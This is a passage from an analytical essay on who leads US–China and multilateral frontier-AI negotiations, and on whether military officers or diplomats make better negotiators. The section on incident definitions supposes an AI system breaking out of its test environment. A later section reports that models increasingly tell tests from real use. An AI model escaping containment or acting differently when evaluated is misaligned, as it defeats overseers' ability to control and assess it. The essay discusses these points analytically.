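# Who should lead international negotiations over frontier AI, and how military backing shapes them

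## What does it mean to lead a negotiation, and to back it with force?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and carrying out a long series of steps on a computer, whereas a narrow system does one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Governments have discussed the risks of frontier AI at international summits since November 2023, when Britain held the first at Bletchley Park, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue of their own. Any government that enters such talks has to decide whom to send (diplomats, military officers, economic officials, intelligence chiefs or technical experts) and whether to back the talks with military force. These are separate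 decisions, although people often confuse them by treating the choice to send a general as a threat in itself. The evidence on each is easy to misread.

What counts as frontier AI is itself open to negotiation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems without setting a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 does set one, applying the term "frontier model" to a general model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, rejects fixed thresholds and also covers specialised models,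 groups of cooperating AI agents and robots. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, but it becomes outdated as methods improve and misses smaller models that become dangerous once connected to the right tools. Defining the frontier by capability follows the danger more closely but leads to disputes over how to measure it.

### What there is to negotiate about

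Warning each other when something goes wrong is probably the least demanding subject to negotiate. At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. This matters because definitions of an incident differ. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident when it leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. Bengio and colleagues use "incident reporting" more broadly, for failures and misuse that are *potentially* harmful. If an AI system broke out of its test environment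 and its developer shut it down before it damaged anything, the narrower definition probably wouldn't cover the event, even though a rival government would want to hear about it. The channel also depends on someone in each country knowing what happened there. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, it found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six.

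The two presidents have gone further on a second subject, human control of military decisions, at least by the American account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC of an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also yet to settle what counts as "major", and "involved" is ambiguous. It could mean that a human reviews and approves an action before the system takes it, which is how Bengio and colleagues define a human in the loop, or only that a commander orders an offensive and then leaves every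 target to software.

Governments could also negotiate about testing before release. Bessent said on 10 November that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their developers release them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is a much smaller step than sharing results, and smaller still than holding back a model because the other side dislikes its results. Even exchanging methods takes work. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and different attempts to break it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often tell a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

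Limits on development would go much further than a telephone line because they would require governments to give up something they want. Two governments might cap the computing power used in a single training run, pause training altogether, or accept an if-then commitment, in which they agree beforehand that a developer must take certain steps, such as stopping to add safeguards, if tests show its model has a particular capability. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

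That leaves enforcement, which includes verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement. The World Internet Conference proposes three levels of verification: reviewing the commitments themselves, checking how models behave, and verifying by technical means. Its study excludes military uses of AI. Verification, however good, only establishes that a breach has happened. Somebody still has to decide how to respond, and force may be one of the options discussed.

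### Who leads

"Leading" talks on any of these subjects can describe several different jobs, and newspapers may use the word for any of them. The principal is the political leader or government that instructs the negotiator and can accept or reject the result. The head of delegation speaks for one side at the table. An expert drafts the text, and may in practice decide whether "incident" includes near misses because nobody else in the room sees why it matters. A mediator works between the sides and represents neither of them. Once the sides have signed, some body has to carry out the deal, which may mean answering the emergency line or checking serial numbers in a data centre.

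The head of delegation is the most visible leader in a negotiation, and so the easiest to overrate. Their power depends on their mandate, which is what the principal has authorised them to offer, accept or refuse.

Suppose a country sends six people to talks on incident warnings. A lieutenant general heads the delegation, sits in the middle and gives the press conferences. But her mandate comes from the finance ministry, in a two-page letter, because her president regards AI as a trade question. Under it, she may promise notice of an incident within 72 hours but may not discuss inspections. On the second morning, the other side offers 24 hours' notice and one visit a year to each country's largest data centre. She and the engineer who drafted her side's text both think this is a good deal, and he tells her that the AI companies at home could meet the shorter deadline. She has no authority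 to accept, so she asks for a recess and telephones the finance minister. He refuses the visits because he wants to save them for a bargain over tariffs, and the talks stall.

A researcher could accurately record this episode in a dataset as "military-led, failed", but military leadership did not cause the failure. A diplomat carrying the same letter would have stalled on the same morning. If the president had instead told the general to settle on any terms her own service could accept, she would have controlled the negotiating position as well as led the talks, and her profession might have affected the outcome.

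Even the general with the two-page letter has some influence, because she chooses what to report home and how strongly to press for a wider mandate. Her uniform may also make the other side more or less likely to believe her. The choice of head can therefore matter even under tight instructions, though who sat at the table is poor evidence of who made the decisions.

### What "force behind the talks" can mean

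The second choice hides as much variety as the first. Take two states, A and B. A fears what B might train in its data centres, and the two are negotiating a limit on the size of training runs. Force could enter in any of these ways:

- Deterrence is a threat meant to stop another side from doing something it has not yet done. *A announces that it will bomb any data centre in which B starts a run above a certain size.*
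- Compellence is a threat, or a limited use of force, meant to make another side change what it is already doing. *B's run is under way, and A says it will strike on Friday unless B shuts it down.*
- Assurance is a believable promise that the threat will not be carried out, or the demand raised, if the other side complies. *A promises that if B stops the run there will be no strike, and no fresh demand next month for half of B's chips.*
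- A sanction for breach is a penalty that the sides attach to an agreement in advance. *The treaty allows A to destroy a data centre if inspectors find a forbidden run inside it.*
- A security guarantee is an outside power's promise to protect a side, or punish a violator, after an agreement. *A third state, C, undertakes to defend B if A attacks although B has kept to the limit.*

Deterrence and compellence differ in what the target has to do. B can satisfy a deterrent threat by not starting a larger training run, and can tell its own public that it never planned one. Under compellence, B has to publicly stop something by A's deadline. This is one reason scholars of coercion generally expect compellence to be harder.

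Both depend on assurance. If B expects to be bombed whatever it does, it has no reason to stop the run. A therefore has to convince B that it will strike if B refuses and that it will hold back if B agrees. These aims can conflict. Moving bombers close to B's border makes A's threat easier to believe but makes its promise of restraint harder to believe.

"Backing the talks with force" could mean making threats during the talks to get an agreement signed, or using treaty penalties or outside guarantees to keep it in place afterwards. Evidence that threats win concessions would not show that outside protection makes agreements last.

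Governments can also apply pressure without force. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Restrictions like these may do a lot of harm, and a government could agree to lift them in exchange for concessions, but they are economic measures and involve no threat of military action.

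### Two separate questions

Who leads and whether force stands behind the talks can vary independently. History offers at least one case of each combination.

| | No force behind the talks | Force behind the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian lead | US–Soviet hotline agreement, 1963 | Dayton agreement on Bosnia, 1995 |
| Military lead | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Korean armistice, 1953 |

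American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva, and neither side threatened force to get it. An American diplomat, Richard Holbrooke, led the Dayton talks after a NATO bombing campaign. Two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but a civilian Navy official headed the American delegation, so "military lead" fits it only loosely. In Korea, officers negotiated while their armies kept fighting.

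So either a general or a diplomat can lead talks with or without a threat of force. But governments tend to send officers when there is a war to stop, and in a war force is present whether or not anybody planned to use it as leverage. A comparison of all officer-led talks with all diplomat-led talks will therefore partly be a comparison of wartime with peacetime.

### Why raw success rates mislead

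This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people use a method mainly in unusually hard or easy cases. Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be.

Comparing success rates with and without threats of force can mislead, because governments may save threats for the hardest disputes. Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 50 the sides nearly agree already, and the other 50 are bitter. Governments use diplomacy without threats in the 50 easy disputes and settle 35 of them, or 70 per cent. They threaten force only in the 50 hard ones and settle 20, or 40 per cent. If diplomacy without threats would have settled only 10 of the hard disputes, or 20 per cent, then threats doubled the success rate where governments used them, even though comparing 70 with 40 suggests that threats do harm. Measuring the effect of threats requires that 20 per cent figure, but there is no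 record of it because nobody tried diplomacy without threats in the hard disputes.

The error can also make force look more effective than it is. If governments threaten only weak opponents who were about to give in, they might settle 45 disputes out of 50 when 44 would have been settled anyway. Threats would then have a success rate of 90 per cent, but would have made the difference in only one dispute. The effect of deterrence is also hard to measure, because a threat that works may prevent the crisis that researchers would have counted.

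Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing disputes that were equally hard before the talks began. They have to judge difficulty from the facts at that time, such as how far apart the sides' demands were or how many earlier attempts had failed. Judging it by whether the talks later collapsed would be circular. Even careful matching misses what leaders knew but never wrote down, which may have been why they made threats or chose a general to negotiate.

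Talks on frontier AI could easily produce the same pattern. If governments give the incident channel to civilian officials and reserve threats for talks on limiting development, the channel will probably succeed first because it requires little of either side. Its success would then be weak evidence for using civilian negotiators or against using force.

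## Who leads the talks on frontier AI now?

The United States and China have held talks on AI since May 2024, and the people in charge have changed almost completely. White House security staff and diplomats ran the first round. By the autumn of 2026, the officials who negotiate tariffs had taken over, while the two presidents held their own meetings.

| Date | Place | Leading for the US | Leading for China | Outcome on AI |
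|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | National Security Council and State Department officials | Foreign ministry officials for North America and Oceania | First government-to-government exchange |
| November 2024 | Lima | President Biden | President Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear use |
| May 2026 | Beijing | President Trump | President Xi | Agreement to start new talks |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice-Premier He | Exchanges on AI within trade talks |
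| 24 September 2026 | Washington | President Trump | President Xi | Dialogue and incident channel |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Washington | Defence official Carras | Senior Colonel Wang | None reported |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | President Trump | President Xi | Reported understanding on military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

Two officials shared the lead for the United States in Geneva, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on the agencies involved in US–China AI talks. One was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The other was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs.

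China chose the department that manages relations with the United States to lead the talks, while the United States chose people who worked on technology, so the two delegations' expertise didn't quite match. Neither government chose its arms controllers, although the State Department has a bureau for arms control and deterrence and the Chinese foreign ministry has a Department of Arms Control.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. It is unclear how much the Geneva delegations contributed to it, but the two leaders made the commitment themselves and did not need anyone's approval.

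The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post both ended after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society blames the channel's end mainly on staffing, arguing that the generalists who led the talks lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. That may have contributed, but Trump's lack of a stake in his predecessor's dialogue seems enough to explain why it ended.

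### How AI became part of the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had published nothing equivalent when Asia Society wrote its briefing the following month.

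The US Treasury usually has little to do with AI. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, took on the subject because Trump had already authorised him to lead the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. Asia Society adds that Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI but only a small staff, who would have to coordinate with many other agencies that want to take part. His role therefore seems to result more from the trade talks than from a judgement that finance ministries are good at negotiating about AI.

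The arrangement was visible in New York on Sunday 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in economic and trade talks with Bessent, who headed the American side, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has AI in its headline but mentions it only in the last sentence of the text, after trade and the implementation of earlier agreements. The American account suggests that AI took up more of the weekend. Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Neither report mentions a technical expert or a military officer, though delegations usually include more people than journalists list.

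Four days later, Xi called for AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China also endorsed the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, but The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributed the new name to the American side.

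Bessent has since been the dialogue's public voice in Washington. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes a speech on 10 November in which he said that the government had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction". Ten days later, The Straits Times reported, an interviewer raised his differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions, and he replied that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Officials tend to say such things, but these statements fit the rest of the record, which shows that Bessent speaks for the American side and Trump decides what it will accept.

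It is unclear whether the dialogue has met as a body of its own. The White House promised a "next" meeting, which suggests it counted the exchanges in New York as the first. Bessent then said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the summit may have served as the second. Berkowitz names no permanent head for either side. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed on at their May summit to handle tariff cuts, is further along. China's commerce ministry said the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

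### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat on either side of Trump. Bessent, rather than Rubio, explained afterwards what the presidents had agreed about AI.

In his CNBC interview the next day, he counted the understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's major achievements. The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own view, includes no reply from Trump on the subject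 and never mentions military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks.

These accounts don't contradict each other, since the principle that AI should always remain under human control would presumably cover AI in weapons. But if the Chinese government had regarded the military point as a joint commitment, its readout would have been an obvious place to record it. The readout did include counternarcotics, the repatriation of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud. A Chinese official who later wanted to deny that Xi had promised anything about weapons could quote the published text.

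The presidents passed up a second opportunity the same day, when they met Vladimir Putin and issued a joint declaration. The text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, says that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It does not mention AI, though the Lima sentence about human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily.

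Even Bessent's own wording varies. His sentence about launching a "major military operation" is narrower than his statement in the same interview, quoted by The Straits Times, that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Diplomats or military lawyers drafting a text would probably have settled on one of these. For now, the understanding consists of what Bessent, a finance minister, told a business channel about a conversation on the conduct of war.

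A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi this year could add something in writing to the record on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was planning the Group of 20 summit around such a meeting. As of early December, the summit is still to come, on 14–15 December, and Xi's attendance isn't certain. On 4 December Trump said that China would be represented in some form but did not say who would come, according to the Romanian news report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

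### The military channel

The US and Chinese defence establishments have a separate channel, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2–3 November. Cynthia Carras, principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the US defence department's policy office, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the People's Liberation Army's Office of International Military Cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) carried the American account.

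Carras is a civilian, so an officer led only one of the two delegations, even in the military-to-military channel.

AI does not seem to have been on the agenda, since neither government's account mentions it. The American account refers to practical ways of communicating in a crisis and to additional channels for doing so. A spokesman for China's defence ministry, quoted in Global Times (2026), said the session was the group's fourth and covered avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Both accounts are only a few sentences long, so somebody may have raised AI without either government reporting it.

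The Chinese military had asked for such a conversation seven weeks earlier. On 16 September Dong Jun, China's defence minister, told the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that countries should engage in "security dialogue" on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and should share experience and write rules. The Pentagon had planned to send Carras, but she withdrew a few days before the forum, and Brigadier General Stacy Kihara, the senior defence official at the US embassy, led the delegation instead, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*. But the forum had delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions, and nothing suggests that Kihara had a mandate to negotiate.

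Contacts between the two militaries have also been easy to interrupt. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments did not agree to restore it until November 2023, and contacts through it remained limited afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises the South China Morning Post. Military contacts have since picked up. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theatre Command in Canada. On 26 September China's foreign ministry said the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication.

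The September summit left two warning systems under construction, with different officials responsible for each. Bessent worked on the one for AI incidents, and the defence establishments are handling the one for military crises. If a software fault caused an uncrewed American vessel to mistake a Chinese patrol boat for a threat and ram it, the collision would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. Unless the two governments agree in advance which line to use, they could spend the first hour working out who should call whom.

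### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists only domestic tasks for it. The force is to coordinate federal work on keeping the American lead in AI, and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) also describes Clayton's new responsibility as domestic technology and economic policy. The appointment therefore does not seem to put him in charge of American policy towards China on AI.

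Fortune names three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the three works for the State Department or the Treasury. The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

This doesn't give Clayton a negotiating role, but he could still influence the talks indirectly. If the force helped decide what American companies must report to the US government after an accident, it would also determine how much Bessent could offer to tell China, because he can't promise to share information that Washington doesn't collect. Michael has the same access to the president as Clayton, so he could bring the Pentagon's view into a discussion that only economic officials seem to hear about on the Chinese side.

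### Multilateral talks

Diplomats have kept a larger role where many countries negotiate together. At the United Nations, the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Ministers and ambassadors represent their governments in the dialogue, while the panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

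Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva through a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Disarmament ambassadors and other foreign ministry officials usually speak for their countries, and military officers and defence ministry lawyers advise them. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, has chaired the group since 2024.

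Defence ministries are more prominent at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. Foreign and defence ministers have jointly hosted the summits, and companies and academics also attend. The summits issue non-binding declarations.

In these forums, the subject largely determines who attends. Ambassadors in New York discuss general AI governance, disarmament diplomats discuss weapons, and defence ministers join talks on military use. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, have taken up safety testing, incident warnings and the conduct of military operations in a single channel that began with trade.

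### Presidents and economic officials

On this evidence, heads of government and economic officials lead the main channel between the United States and China. Trump and Xi made or announced each commitment of 2026, and Bessent and He conducted the most senior talks in between. Diplomats led the talks in Geneva and were present in Shenzhen. Military officers have so far had no visible part in the AI talks.

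The same officials therefore negotiate AI and unrelated disputes on the same schedule. The trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027, as Ng notes, and the people who must decide whether to extend it would also have to define an AI incident. This could help, because a government may give way on AI to get something it wants on tariffs. But a dispute over soybeans could also delay an emergency line that both sides want.

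The record is too short to show whether economic officials lead AI talks better or worse than diplomats or military officers would. They have mostly handled the least demanding subjects, on which the two presidents had already decided to agree. The record also doesn't show who writes their instructions. A general or an engineer whom no report names may have drafted the terms of the incident channel. But both governments were willing to assign AI to negotiators with direct access to their leaders, even though neither negotiator's office specialises in the technology.

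## Does it matter whether the negotiator is a diplomat or a soldier?

The choice between a diplomat and a soldier probably matters less than people who argue about it think, and it matters mainly because the two know different things and belong to different institutions. Critics of sending a soldier usually worry that he will be too quick to threaten, while supporters usually argue that nobody will accuse a general of weakness. Political scientists have tested versions of both ideas, but mostly on presidents and governments and much less on negotiators.

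### What each profession could change

A negotiator has to know what her side can safely give up, and whether anyone could check that the other side had given up the same. On military uses of AI, an officer will often know both better than a diplomat. The reported understanding that no major operation should begin without human involvement is an example. An officer who has commanded drone units knows what happens when the enemy jams the radio link, so he can judge whether his own side could keep a rule that a person must confirm each strike. He can also guess where the other army might hide a breach. A diplomat is more likely to know which kinds of inspection governments have accepted before, and which ones the other government refused and why. Neither has much advantage on training runs and model tests, because the people who know what would be lost under a limit mostly work for AI companies.

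Armed forces may also carry out rules more willingly if a fellow officer wrote them. If a vice-admiral promises that ships' captains will answer an emergency call within ten minutes, he can ask the fleet commander directly whether they can. A diplomat who made the same promise would have to send it through two ministries, with less assurance that the captains could keep it. But the diplomat's promise would commit more of the government, because foreign ministries customarily speak for the whole state. The other side may wonder whether the treasury or the intelligence agencies feel bound by what an admiral said. If the talks concern how companies train their models, neither the admiral nor the diplomat has command over the people who would have to change what they do.

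When a general says her army could accept a ban on fully automatic target selection, the other side has some reason to believe her, since her own soldiers would suffer if she were wrong. A diplomat who says the same thing is relaying someone else's assessment. Diplomats are more credible on what their government intends, because many have dealt with the same foreign officials for years and will need to keep working with them.

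Diplomats write agreements for a living, and a practised one would not have left "human involvement" undefined. They also know how to word a paragraph so that two governments that disagree can both sign it, but that skill can be dangerous in an operating procedure. A lieutenant who answers the emergency line at three in the morning needs to know whether to wake the minister, and she can't learn that from a tactfully vague paragraph. Officers regularly write instructions for tired people, so they may write the better draft for an incident channel.

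Officers also have budgets and programmes to protect. An air force general who hopes to buy five hundred autonomous aircraft is badly placed to judge a treaty that bans them, and may sincerely believe that the ban would be a disaster. A diplomat has no procurement budget to defend. This difference seems to me a small worry in talks about telephone lines but a serious one in talks about weapons. One can reply that the soldier knows which programmes his service privately considers useless, and can offer to give them up. Diplomats have interests of their own too, and one who has spent three years on a negotiation may want a signature more than a good agreement.

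The deal also has to win support at home. A general's support reassures legislators who fear that the diplomats conceded too much, but that doesn't mean a general should lead the talks. A general who negotiated the deal would be defending her own work when she testified for it. A chief of staff who took no part in the talks may well persuade more people by saying that the armed forces can accept the result.

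### The army as a second audience

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of why an international deal needs support at home. He described negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators look for terms that both governments can sign. At the second, each has to get those terms past whoever at home can block them, which may be a parliament, a party, a ministry or an army. Putnam called this step ratification, and included informal consent as well as formal votes. A side's "win-set" is the set of terms that would be ratified at home, and agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

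Suppose states A and B are negotiating over how many times a year inspectors may visit each other's largest data centres. B won't trust a limit on training runs without at least four visits. A's president would accept up to six. But A's armed forces do classified work in the same buildings, and the chiefs of staff will accept two at most. A's senate has never approved a security treaty that the chiefs opposed. The president and B could agree on four, five or six visits, but the senate would reject any of these deals.

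A more gifted diplomat would not change this, but an officer might if she could find out what the chiefs fear. If they object more to the inspectors' cameras than to the inspectors, for example, A could offer five visits without cameras, and the chiefs might drop their opposition. The officer could learn this as an adviser to the delegation or from an office at home, while a diplomat led the talks. However, once the chiefs know that the treaty depends on them, they have reason to ask for something in return for their consent, such as a new data centre of their own.

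A small win-set can also be useful. If B had been bluffing and could accept two visits, A's diplomat might get that figure by explaining, truthfully, that the chiefs would block anything higher. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, similarly argues that a dovish leader who faces a hawkish opposition at home has more leverage abroad. The foreign government would rather keep dealing with the dove, so it has a reason to concede enough to keep him in office. A diplomat can say "my generals will never accept it" more comfortably than a general can.

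### Are soldiers quicker to use force?

Scholars have disagreed about this since at least the 1950s. One school holds that military training teaches people to see force as a normal and effective tool. The other, which goes back to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), holds that professional officers want large armies but are slow to use them, partly because their own people die in the fighting.

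Richard Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilians in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). Horowitz and Stam (2012) re-examined the table of advice in his appendix in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, a draft of an article they published two years later. They found that senior officers in the early Cold War, excluding commanders in the field, were no keener than civilians on deployments or war. But once a war had begun, the officers were more likely to favour escalation.

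Gelpi and Feaver (2002) found much the same pattern over a longer period and with a different method. They compared the share of veterans in the American executive and legislature from 1816 to 1992 with the country's record in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. When the share of veterans was higher, the United States was less likely to start a dispute, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. Gelpi and Feaver use veterans as a stand-in for officers because earlier research found that veterans' opinions on force were closer to those of serving officers than to those of civilians who had never served. In their later book, *Choosing Your Battles*, they compare civilian and military opinion directly, and find that civilian elites favour more intervention and military professionals more restraint.

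The historical link is less certain than the dates make it seem. Many veterans serve in government in the decades after a big war, when a country may have other reasons to avoid conflict, so part of the effect could come from the period rather than the veterans. But Betts's crises and the opinion evidence support the same conclusion, and I can't see how this objection would explain all three.

These findings all come from the United States, where civilians firmly control the armed forces. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004), the first quantitative test across countries, found instead that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control. One explanation is that American officers are cautious because civilians can punish them for a failed use of force, and that officers lose this caution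 without civilian control.

Another explanation, from Kim (2016), is that a state with a hostile neighbour that claims part of its territory tends both to build a large army, which makes military rule more likely, and to get into fights. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* found that military dictatorships looked more aggressive than civilian ones, but only in disputes about territory, and that the difference disappeared after controlling for territorial rivalries. This is the selection effect again, since generals may govern in dangerous places without making them more dangerous. The question is still open, and *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) describes the cross-national findings as mixed.

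Horowitz and Stam's own study suggests that both schools were wrong to group people who had served in combat with those who had served without seeing any. They collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and compared how often leaders in each group started a militarised dispute. The comparison used 10,683 observations up to 2001, most of them covering one year of one leader's rule.

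| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Service without combat | 18% |

In Horowitz and Stam's 2012 draft, service without combat raised the chance of a dispute by 55 per cent compared with no service, and a rebel background raised it by 58 per cent compared with no rebel background. These estimates account for factors such as the state's power and whether another state had recently challenged it. In the published article, the same two groups were the most likely to start disputes and wars. Combat veterans were hardly different from civilians, except in military regimes and severe autocracies, where they were more likely to start disputes. Horowitz and Stam think these regimes promote men whom combat made more aggressive, while other political systems screen them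 out.

Before controls, leaders with combat experience started disputes in about 22 per cent of observations, compared with 14 per cent for leaders without any service. Most of this gap disappears when similar states are compared, so the raw figures are misleading as evidence that combat experience causes aggression.

"Soldier" therefore seems too broad a category for choosing a negotiator. An American or British officer is probably not especially eager to start a fight. The finding about escalation is more worrying if talks already take place under a threat, since an officer might be reluctant to make the first threat but then want to carry it out on a large scale. Horowitz and Stam also cite survey data from Feaver and Gelpi in which Americans with military experience tended to see China as a greater threat than other Americans did. An officer with that view might ask for better verification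 or turn down a deal that was good enough.

### Do hawks make peace more easily?

Richard Nixon built much of his career on anti-communism, then flew to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. The idea behind the saying "only Nixon could go to China" is that a leader known for toughness can make peace with an enemy and suffer less political damage than one known for softness.

Schultz (2005) modeled this logic formally in *The Politics of Risking Peace*. Two states that distrust each other have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate, and neither knows at first what the other wants. One state's leader also has to worry about voters. When a dove offers cooperation, voters can't tell whether the enemy has become trustworthy or the leader would have made the offer regardless. Voters learn more from a hawk's offer, because a hawk wouldn't normally make one. The best placed leader is a moderate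 hawk, who is willing to offer cooperation and whose offer voters will trust.

In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested how people respond when a hawk or a dove pursues reconciliation with a foreign enemy. They found that hawks were better placed at home to begin it, because people had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it and came to see the hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence on cause and effect than a comparison of real presidents, who choose when to make peace. But survey respondents aren't taking cues from a party or voting in an election, so the experiments don't measure how many votes a treaty would gain in a legislature.

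Doves may have the advantage abroad. In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) ran two further survey experiments on how the public in the other country responds, and found that a foreign dove elicited more support for cooperation than a foreign hawk. People have more reason to think that a dove is sincere. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a 2025 article in *International Security*, argues that a leader must be both able to deliver peace at home and willing to make it, and that hawks more easily meet the first condition and doves the second. Nixon's trip to China is therefore a poor guide to how hawks usually behave, because the average hawk would not make such a trip.

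I think it is mostly a mistake to treat a military uniform as a sign of hawkishness and send a general for that reason. "Hawk" describes a person's known views about an adversary, and officers hold many views. Voters also learn something when a hawkish president offers peace, because he has chosen to do so at some risk to his career. An officer at the table is following instructions, so voters learn little from her presence about whether the deal is wise, and most will never know her name.

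Trump, for example, has been reluctant to add guardrails to AI. If he later agreed to limit training runs, Americans who share that reluctance might take his agreement as evidence that the danger had become serious, whether Bessent or a lieutenant general had negotiated the text. An officer would add to that evidence only if people thought she could have objected, as a chief of staff who testifies independently can.

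### What diplomats add

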